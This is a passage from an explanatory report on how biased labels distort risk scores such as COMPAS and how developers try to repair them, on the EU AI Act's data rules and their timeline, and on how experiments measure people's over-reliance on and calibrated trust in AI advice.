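| All rated low risk | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| Rated like the recorded reoffenders | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All rated higher risk | 4% | 37% | 94% |

The arrest records are the same in every row. If COMPAS had rated the unrecorded reoffenders as it rated the recorded ones, a "higher risk" rating would have been right for 77 percent of white defendants but only 63 percent of Black defendants, and Northpointe's defence would fail. If it had rated them all low risk, the gap in false positive rates would be smaller than ProPublica reported. An auditor cannot determine from the arrest data alone which row is closest to the truth.

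Adding a fairness rule does not repair flawed data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that if both the training data and the test data contain errors that vary by race, an algorithm that passes a fairness test is fair only with respect to the recorded data. The survey also relays advice against using COMPAS data to demonstrate new fairness methods without considering the data's context.

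### A better label and new data

Replacing the label is the most direct repair. Developers train a model on each outcome they have on file, then use a measure of the target outcome to compare the people each model selects. When Obermeyer's team did this, training on illness instead of cost raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. That share was 46.5 percent in the team's simulated fairer list, which suggests that a better label may leave much of the error unrepaired.

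If no better label exists, someone has to collect one. Suppose the county's assessors find that 60 of the 300 villagers they visited need help and that 36 of the 60 are already on file. The records therefore miss 24 of 60, or 40 percent. If they list nobody wrongly, the county can correct a villager's score by dividing it by the share of need that the records capture:

corrected score = 12% / (1 − 0.40) = 20%

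The estimate of 40 percent has a standard error of about 6 points, so the corrected score could easily be 18 or 22 percent. Either is still much closer to the true figure than 12 percent. But the correction divides every villager's score by the same 0.6, and referrals probably miss some villagers more than others. A person who never sees a doctor may have a score near zero, which would stay near zero after the correction. The county could instead train a new model on the assessors' findings alone, but with only 60 positive cases from the villages, that model could use only a few features.

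### Finding mislabelled examples with confident learning

Checking every record by hand costs too much, so developers look for the ones most likely to be wrong. Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt and colleagues developed, does this in five steps:

1. Split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model judges a record it has learned from.
2. For each label, calculate the average probability that the models give it among records that carry it. This average becomes the label's threshold.
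3. Mark a record as suspect if the probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold.
4. Count the suspects of each kind to estimate how often one label replaces another.
5. Send the suspects to people for checking, or remove them, and train the model again.

Suppose the people listed as in need have an average predicted probability of need of 55 percent. The method would then flag someone listed as not in need, but with a probability of 70 percent, as a suspected omission. In 2021 Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller applied the method to the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio datasets. Human checkers confirmed about half of the suspected errors, and the team estimated that an average of at least 3.3 percent of the labels across the ten test sets were wrong.

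The method looks for records that disagree with the pattern in the rest of the data, so it is poor at finding errors that are part of that pattern. For example, the county's second model flagged 44 villagers whom the records list as not in need. If assessors visited all 44, they would find only 4 who needed help. The other 76 of the 80 missing villagers would remain undiscovered, because on file they look like everyone else without an entry.

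If clerks had lost the 80 entries at random, the missing villagers would have had the same prescriptions and hospital visits as the recorded ones. The model would flag about 67 of them along with 40 people who needed no help, and checking those 107 files would repair most of the damage. Many experiments on noisy labels, including those by Ceccon's team in 2025, flip labels at random within a group. Confident learning handles this kind of error best, so results from such experiments are a poor guide to how it performs on records with a systematic gap.

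### Reweighting

Reweighting leaves the records alone but makes some count for more in training. In a common version, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed, each combination of group and label gets the weight

weight = (share of people in the group × share with the label) / share with both

In the county's records, 50 percent of people are villagers, 15 percent are listed as in need, and 6 percent are both. A listed villager therefore gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.15/0.06, or 1.25. The same formula gives a listed townsperson 0.83, an unlisted villager 0.97 and an unlisted townsperson 1.04. After weighting, villagers and townspeople both have a recorded rate of need of 15 percent, so the model no longer learns that villagers need less help.

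This happens to help the villagers because the true rates are equal. The formula would make the recorded rates equal even if villagers needed twice as much help. It also leaves both rates 5 points below the true 20 percent, because it adds no evidence about the people nobody referred. Amsterdam used a similar adjustment for Smart Check, and its early gains did not carry over to the pilot.

Developers also use weights to correct sampling bias. If a sample has 950 townspeople and 50 villagers, giving each villager a weight of 19 makes the two groups count equally. But the villagers' data still come from only 50 people, so one unusual villager now has as much influence as 19 townspeople. The results from Alloula's team suggest that developers should first check whether a group needs the extra weight.

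### Multicalibration

A score can be calibrated for the groups an auditor checks but miscalibrated for others. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5 percent of women with a high score were rearrested within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, which Broward County did not use.

Checking each characteristic separately can still miss errors. In this invented example, every person has a score of 20 percent, and each cell contains 100 people.

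| Actual rate of need | Under 75 | 75 and over | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Villages | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both places | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The score is perfectly calibrated by place and by age, yet it is 10 points wrong for everybody in the table. *Multicalibration*, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once, including combinations such as villagers under 75. For every group g in a chosen collection and every score s,

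average outcome among people in g with score s = s, within a small tolerance

A simple algorithm achieves this on held-out data:

1. Choose the groups, or a family of simple rules that can define them.
2. Search for a group and a score at which the average outcome differs from the score by more than the tolerance.
3. Shift the scores of those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such group remains.

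The process must end because each correction reduces the average squared error, which cannot exceed 1 or fall below 0. If a group makes up a share w of the data and its scores are wrong by an average of d, shifting those scores by d reduces that error by w × d². If every correction affects at least 5 percent of people, whose scores are off by an average of at least 5 percentage points, the algorithm needs at most 1/(0.05 × 0.05²), or 8,000, corrections. In practice it usually needs far fewer.

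In 2024 Dutch Hansen and colleagues tested multicalibration on tabular, image and text data and found that it helped more when a model was poorly calibrated to begin with. Models with good overall calibration were often close to multicalibrated already. In 2025 a team at Meta published MCGrad, a version that does not require developers to list the groups in advance, and reported that the company used it in hundreds of models. Meta's use shows that the method can run at scale, but Meta has plentiful outcomes to check predictions against, and a county or a court often does not.

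The method is less reliable for small groups, because chance produces large apparent errors in them. The impossibility result also still applies, so if groups have different outcome rates, better calibration does not equalise the average scores of those who turn out positive.

Multicalibration can even do harm when the label is biased. Suppose the county starts with a model that ignores place and gives everyone a score of 15 percent. The recorded rate is 18 percent in the town and 12 percent in the villages, so the algorithm adjusts the scores to match. But the true rate is 20 percent in both places, so the adjustment increases the error for villagers from 5 points to 8. An auditor who used the same records would approve it.

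### Documenting a dataset

All these repairs depend on knowing how the data was produced. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a "datasheet" containing answers to standard questions about why its makers created it, whom it includes, how they collected and labelled the data, which uses it suits and who maintains it.

For the county, the most useful entry would be "A person is listed as in need only after a doctor's referral. Eleven villages have no doctor." A developer who read that would know not to treat a missing entry as a sign of good health. For the Broward data, a datasheet that gave the follow-up rule separately for people who were and were not rearrested might have exposed ProPublica's error sooner. The datasheet should also mention that, according to Northpointe, the file lacks several risk factors that COMPAS uses, and that ProPublica matched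 court records to scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, ProPublica found that 3.75 percent of matches were wrong.

A datasheet contains only what its writers know and choose to disclose. It can point an auditor to a likely fault, but someone still has to measure that fault.

### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of this advice into law for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and medicine. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test them. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, their data practices must address:

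- design choices, the origin of the data, and how developers labelled, cleaned and updated them
- assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent"
- whether the available data are sufficient and suitable
- possible biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs
- measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
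- gaps in the data and how to fill them

The data must also suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people it will affect, and contain as few mistakes and gaps as developers can manage. The data must reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. If developers build a system without training a model, these rules apply only to the test data.

The duty to state assumptions comes closest to the first step of an audit. A developer who trained on cost would have to write down the assumption that cost represents need, and would then find it harder to overlook the difference. But Article 10 sets no numerical limit on error and does not specify whether to prioritize calibration or equal error rates. It also does not expressly require anyone to compare the label with an independent measure, so a developer could document a poor proxy carefully and still use it.

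Checking for bias often requires sensitive data that privacy law restricts. A new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, lets providers of high-risk systems use data on matters such as ethnicity, health or religion when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also secure the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, record their reasons for using it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Organisations that use high-risk systems, and the makers and users of other AI systems, may do the same under the same conditions, but Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias. This could help a hospital that wants to test a product it has bought. It would not by itself solve the problem at the UK's DWP, where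 too few claimants had answered the equality questions.

#### When the rules apply

As of December 2026, Article 10 is not yet binding on high-risk systems because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules.

| Systems | Date on which Article 10 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
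| Products covered by Annex I and their safety components, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply |

The rules for older systems leave a large gap. A private employer could buy a recruitment tool in November 2027 and use it for years without its data having to meet Article 10, provided nobody significantly changes its design. A welfare office's tool of the same age would have to comply by August 2030.

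Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. A developer who follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes a draft that would define how to measure the representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness of datasets. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists the planned standard on bias, prEN 18283, as unfinished.

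## Do people notice when a recommendation is wrong?

Audits and better labels leave some errors in place, so the last check is the person who reads the recommendation. Suppose a system that gives yes-or-no advice is wrong in 20 percent of cases. A reviewer overturns half of the wrong recommendations and 10 percent of the correct ones. The share of wrong decisions is then

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.18

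In every 100 cases, the reviewer fixes 10 errors and adds 8, so review removes only 2 errors overall. The table compares this reviewer with others.

| Reviewer | Wrong advice overturned | Correct advice overturned | Wrong decisions if the system errs in 20% of cases | Wrong decisions if it errs in 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Accepts nearly everything | 10% | 1% | 18.8% | 5.5% |
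| The reviewer above | 50% | 10% | 18% | 12% |
| Suspicious | 80% | 30% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Discerning | 50% | 2% | 11.6% | 4.4% |

If the system is wrong in a share e of cases, review reduces errors only when

share of wrong advice overturned / share of correct advice overturned > (1 − e)/e

When 20 percent of a system's recommendations are wrong, a reviewer reduces errors only if they are more than 4 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one. When 5 percent are wrong, they must be more than 19 times as likely. A reviewer who reduced errors with an old system can therefore increase them with a more accurate one.

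Following wrong recommendations is called *over-reliance*, and rejecting right ones is *under-reliance*. Both can vary between groups. Suppose the county's system is wrong for 10 percent of townspeople and 30 percent of villagers. A caseworker who overturns half of the wrong advice and 10 percent of the correct advice for both groups raises the error rate to 14 percent for townspeople and lowers it to 22 percent for villagers. But the caseworker may be looking at the same empty file that led to the model's errors. If the caseworker therefore catches only a fifth of the errors about villagers, the villagers' error rate ends up at 31 percent, slightly worse than with no review.

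### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers measure how often people catch errors by deliberately introducing some. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in *JAMA* that used systematically biased advice and recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, according to the medical news site MDedge.

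Each clinician saw two vignettes without advice, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the patient's X-ray. Without advice, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent.

| Advice | Change in accuracy, points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
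| Standard, with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased, with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations of the biased advice recovered 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference.

The clinicians' accuracy fell about four times as much with biased advice as it rose with standard advice. If both effects held in a hospital, they would cancel out when biased advice reached 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3), or about 20 percent, of cases. Average accuracy would then be the same as without the system, but the patients affected by the bias would get worse diagnoses.

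Language models might be even more misleading, because they write fluently and sound sure. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Trials do show, though, that doctors can miss a language model's errors even after training. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. The trial's registry entry, reproduced by MedPath, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant,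 and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 percent in the flawed-advice group. Only half of the recommendations in the flawed-advice group contained errors, so if its doctors did as well as the other group on the error-free half, they scored about 28 points lower on the flawed half. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the doctors probably never saw the errors.

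Unlike Jabbour's study, the trial did not measure how accurate doctors were without advice. Its comparison group received good advice, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. A doctor who would have missed a diagnosis without advice still counts as misled. Jabbour's study is therefore better evidence that bad advice turns right answers into wrong ones. The trial also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of a way to reduce doctors' reliance on wrong advice, used ChatGPT-5.1 and again planted errors in half of the recommendations.

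Experience helps people somewhat to notice when a recommendation is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

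### When accuracy stays the same

Advice can also change people's decisions without changing how many they get right. Suppose 100 people have a disease and 100 do not. Without advice, a doctor detects 70 of the cases and raises 10 false alarms. With advice, the doctor detects 90 and raises 30 false alarms. Either way, 160 of the 200 decisions are right.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these two aspects of performance. Let H be the doctor's true positive rate, F the false positive rate, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

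discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination is 1.81 with and without advice. With advice, the threshold drops from +0.38 to −0.38, so the doctor needs less evidence to say yes.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a shift of this kind in an experiment with 20 decisions per person. People who saw no recommendations kept a cautious threshold for saying yes, while designs that gave recommendations made people more likely to say yes. Experts were better than novices at telling cases apart, but their thresholds moved just as much. The experiment was small and needs repeating with other tasks. If the result holds, a hospital that checked only whether its doctors were as accurate as before could miss a large rise in unnecessary treatment.

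### What planted errors can show about practice

In a vignette study, the researchers know the right answer and randomly choose who gets bad advice, so they can be fairly confident that the advice caused the difference between the groups. They can be less sure how large the effect would be in a hospital.

One reason is that planted errors are common. They made up 30 percent of the later suggestions in the mammogram study and half of the recommendations that Qazi's treatment group received. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but people might stop looking for them.

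People in these experiments may also have good reason to follow the advice. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, discusses an experiment in which participants learned that an AI was 85 percent accurate and then saw training examples that matched this figure. In the test it was 58 percent accurate, partly because the researchers had deliberately flipped eight of its 36 predictions. Collins is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information designed to deceive them. The objection is fair, because someone who is right 70 percent of the time alone should usually defer to a system that is right 85 percent of the time. But following the advice can still lead to mistakes in practice, because a hospital can also believe an accuracy figure that is wrong for some of its patients, as with the health algorithm that predicted cost.

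In another respect, vignettes probably make errors too easy to catch. They usually include the evidence against the advice, whereas errors caused by missing records leave no such evidence. A caseworker who knows the county's villages might still suspect a missing referral, and vignettes don't measure that advantage either.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, also occurs outside experiments. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. They rejected most of the errors, unlike the inexperienced mammogram readers. But doctors who could override the health-cost score corrected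 little of its bias.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors copied an AI's output wholesale. The trial compared the notes of doctors who had help from the chatbot, PreA, with the notes of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. However, the comparison did not test whether doctors would catch a specific error.

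The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It also describes how people using older automated systems act on incorrect advice and overlook problems that the system fails to flag. Most of the experiments above test the first error. The second puts the county's villagers at risk, because the caseworker may never open the file of someone the system didn't flag.

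### Keeping a system's bias after it is gone

Wrong advice may also affect later decisions that people make alone. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants looked at images of dark and light cells and applied a simple rule about which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled each image positive or negative. It was right about 50 of 60 images but always wrong about images with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light. The researchers then switched the AI off and showed participants more images.

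The same laboratory has since repeated the experiment. Vicente, Matute and colleagues tested medical students in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (2025). Vicente and Matute mainly studied warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), but they also included people who received AI advice without a warning. The table shows how often participants misjudged the kind of image that the AI always got wrong.

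| Participants | With AI advice | After the AI was off | Comparison group, no advice in either phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 online volunteers, 2023 | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% |
| 86 medical students, 2025 | 35% | 26% | 1%, then 1% |
| 162 online volunteers, 2026 | 35% | 24% | 4%, then 6% |

In another of the 2023 experiments, the error rate barely fell when the AI was turned off, from 37 to 33 percent. A second group did the task alone first and had an error rate of 7 percent, but this rose to 37 percent once the advice began, so practice at doing the task correctly gave no visible protection.

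The bias also spread to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer. The medical students who had used the AI classified 76 percent of these in the direction of its earlier mistakes, compared with 39 percent in the group that had not used it. Correct advice also had a lasting but very small effect. On images that the AI had classified correctly, the students who had used it went on to make almost no errors, while the other group had an error rate of about 2 percent.

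Many participants knew the AI made mistakes. In one of the 2023 experiments, 58 percent of the advised group said they had noticed errors, and in another, 81 percent of participants said so. In 2026, 81 percent of the people who received advice but no warning noticed errors, and on average they estimated the error rate at 19 percent, close to the true rate of 17 percent. They still misjudged a third of the images on which the AI was wrong. People can know roughly how often a system fails without recognising the failures.

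The remaining errors may have occurred because participants learned a new rule from the AI's labels, or because they were slow to start looking carefully again. The spread to ambiguous images fits the first explanation better. The evidence covers only a short period. The 2026 experiments took about 14 minutes, and participants received no feedback that could have corrected them. All three studies also used the same artificial task, and Vicente and colleagues acknowledge that the effect has not been widely shown to replicate or transfer to other settings.

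Glickman and Sharot (2024) provide support from a different laboratory in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified the sets as more sad 65 percent of the time.

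The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, its answers had a 3-point bias. When they trained it on random labels with that bias, it answered "more sad" every time. Random labels can't be predicted from the faces, so the network could do no better than always choosing the more common answer, which is right 53 percent of the time.

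New participants then judged faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They switched in 33 percent of the cases where it disagreed with them. Their initial answers also changed, even though they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that set. They said "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before working with the network, 56.3 percent on average while working with it, and 61.4 percent in the last block. A chain of people who learned from one another showed no such increase.

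The participants in this experiment were still working with the AI, so it is not quite a replication and does not show how long the bias lasts without the AI. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 782 people. Stereotyped recommendations made participants' first impressions of men and women more stereotyped, while recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias. These experiments do not show how long the bias lasts either, because they did not test participants after the recommendations stopped.

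People can also be influenced by advice without noticing. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes experiments in which biased writing suggestions shifted participants' attitudes, and most participants did not notice the bias or its effect on them. If caseworkers or doctors absorb a system's bias in this way, they may pass it into the next set of training labels, even through cases they decide without the system.

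### Rejecting good advice

People can also give up on a system that performs better than they do. *Algorithm aversion*, a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, named this tendency. In their forecasting experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make predictions, and err, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

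Algorithm aversion and automation bias can both occur, and which one does may depend partly on when the AI makes its first errors. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start were less inclined to follow it afterwards. For this reason, Vicente and Matute kept the AI's systematic errors out of the first ten images. Dratsch's team also began with ten correct suggestions. Both experiments gave people time to build trust before the errors began, which probably increased over-reliance. People might instead distrust a system that made an obvious mistake on its first day.

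Doctors may also fail to use a model's good advice even when they haven't seen it make an error. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 US doctors access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have dismissed correct answers, but others may have asked poor questions and never seen the model's best answers, so aversion may not explain the whole gap.

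### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

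This is a strict comparison, so the result does not mean that AI advice makes people's decisions worse on average. If a caseworker is right 70 percent of the time, a system 80 percent and the two together 77 percent, the system has helped the caseworker, but the county would have made fewer errors by always following the system.

According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI did best when people working alone were better at the task than the AI, and when the task was to create something, such as text. Perhaps people who are good at a task can also tell more easily when the advice is wrong. A system with a systematic error can be more accurate than caseworkers on average but less accurate for one group. In the county, the caseworker's judgement could be most valuable for villagers, provided the caseworker knows something the records leave out.

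The average depends on the quality of the experiments behind it. In *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins complains that many studies in this field have too few participants and that fewer than 10 percent of the papers he has read have openly available data. Pooling small studies reduces random error, but not the bias that comes from publishing some results and not others.

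Most of the experiments also predate current language models, and later trials have given mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) contrasts Goh's result with a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks. It also cites recent work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are trained in AI or use the model collaboratively. Qazi's doctors had received AI training and scored well when the advice was error-free, but they still scored much lower when it was wrong.

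## How is calibrated trust measured?

A caseworker's trust is *calibrated* when it matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See gave this idea its standard form in 2004, building on earlier research on people who operate automated machinery. They use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what a system can do, and "distrust" for trust that falls short. They cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

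Trust can be right on average but wrong for every group. Suppose the county's system is right for 90 percent of townspeople and 70 percent of villagers, and half the files come from each place. A caseworker who expects it to be right 80 percent of the time is correct on average, but trusts it 10 points too little in the town and 10 points too much in the villages. Lee and See therefore add two more properties. *Resolution* is how closely trust follows changes in reliability, so a caseworker who expects 81 percent in the town and 79 percent in the villages has poor resolution. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or situation, or to the system as a whole. Both matter most when errors are systematic, because the system is then more reliable for some kinds of case than others.

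### What people say about their trust

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the system. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), participants rated four statements on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." But these ratings don't show whether trust is calibrated, because nobody can say whether 5 out of 7 is too much trust in a system that is right 80 percent of the time.

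Trust ratings also predict behaviour only loosely because, as Lee and See note, reliance depends on time pressure and people's confidence in their own judgement as well as on trust. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI explained about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed its advice.

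Even if trust scores perfectly predicted who follows an AI's advice, they would not show who follows it only when it is right. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more were slightly more likely to accept both its correct and its wrong advice. Two groups also had almost the same average trust, 4.45 and 4.40, although one accepted correct advice noticeably more often. Lee and See cite a more surprising result, in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed more of its failures than low scorers did, 53 percent compared with 19 percent.

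### Answering before and after the advice

Most researchers now use a two-step experiment borrowed from studies of how people take advice from one another. A participant answers a question alone, sees the system's advice and answers again. The first answer shows what the participant would have done without help.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from software. The software classified 86 percent of reviews correctly overall, but the researchers gave each person 16 reviews of which it had classified only half correctly, so that there would be enough wrong advice to study.

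They count only the cases in which the person's initial answer differs from the advice. This narrows over-reliance to giving up a right answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance to keeping a wrong answer against correct advice. Two rates describe how well a person avoids these mistakes:

rate of switching to correct advice = switches to correct advice / cases where the person was wrong and the system right

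rate of keeping a correct answer = correct answers kept / cases where the person was right and the system wrong

Schemmer and colleagues call these rates relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). Each runs from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on both.

Suppose a caseworker reviews 100 files for which the county knows the right answer. Working alone, the caseworker gets 60 right, and the system gets 80 right. They give the same answer on 60 files, and that answer is right on 50 and wrong on 10. On 30 files the caseworker is wrong and the system is right, and the caseworker switches to the system's answer on 18 of these, or 60 percent. On the other 10 the caseworker is right and the system is wrong, and the caseworker keeps the original answer on 4, or 40 percent.

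The caseworker switched to the system's advice 60 percent of the time when it was correct, and just as often when it was wrong (6 cases out of 10). Someone who switched at random could do equally well. The caseworker's accuracy still rose from 60 to 72 percent, because the system was right in three-quarters of their disagreements.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the two-step design to advice from language models and divides the rate of switching to correct advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. This caseworker's ratio is 0.6/0.6, or 1, which means the caseworker shows no ability to tell good advice from bad.

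In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw advice without explanations mostly kept their original answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. They switched to correct advice in only 30 percent of cases and to wrong advice in 28 percent. Schemmer and colleagues took the fact that people kept 72 percent of their correct answers against wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates don't support that interpretation.

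### Why overall agreement is misleading

The caseworker and the system agreed on 60 of the 100 files from the start, and the caseworker switched to the system's answer in another 24, so their final answers match in 84. Two other caseworkers with the same initial answers could also reach 84 percent agreement.

| Caseworker | Switches to correct advice | Keeps a correct answer | Agrees with the system | Final answers that are right |
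|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 18 of 30 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 84% | 72% |
| Discerning | 24 of 30 (80%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 84% | 84% |
| Easily misled | 14 of 30 (47%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 84% | 64% |

A manager who tracked only agreement with the system would treat all three caseworkers alike, even though the discerning caseworker makes less than half as many errors as the easily misled one.

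Measuring agreement separately for correct and wrong advice helps, but the results can still mislead without people's initial answers. The original caseworker ends up agreeing with 68 of the 80 correct recommendations (85 percent) and 16 of the 20 wrong ones (80 percent). The difference arises because the caseworker and the system often reached the same correct answer independently, but it looks like a slight ability to spot errors.

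In some experiments, people's agreement with the AI does rise without a clear benefit. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high made people agree with it more often but did not reliably make them more accurate.

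The two rates can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose advice came with similar examples switched to correct advice more often than people who saw only the features behind the advice, but kept fewer of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. Merging the rates into one score would hide this trade-off. A combined score can also rise simply because people follow more advice and most of it is correct.

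In the two-step design, people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, or may examine the advice more carefully than they would at work. Schemmer and colleagues suggest instead using past unaided decisions to model what each person would have answered without advice, though this would replace a direct observation with an estimate.

The two rates also leave out the 10 files that both the caseworker and the system got wrong, because the advice did not cause those mistakes. A county that looked only at these rates would overlook 10 of the 28 wrong final answers.

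### Comparing people with the best possible decision

Error counts and accuracy rates can support opposite conclusions about whether someone follows a system too much. Of the caseworker's 28 wrong final answers, 16 match wrong advice and 12 reject correct advice, which suggests that following the system too much is the larger problem. But the caseworker is right 72 percent of the time and the system 80 percent, so always following the system would have led to fewer errors.

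*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) resolves this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's own answer and the advice, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. Even the ideal decision-maker makes mistakes, because nobody could know in advance exactly which recommendations will fail.

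In the county, suppose the only useful clue is whether a file is full or thin. The 40 disagreements divide as follows:

| | System right | Caseworker right |
|---|---|---|
| Full file | 28 | 4 |
| Thin file | 2 | 6 |

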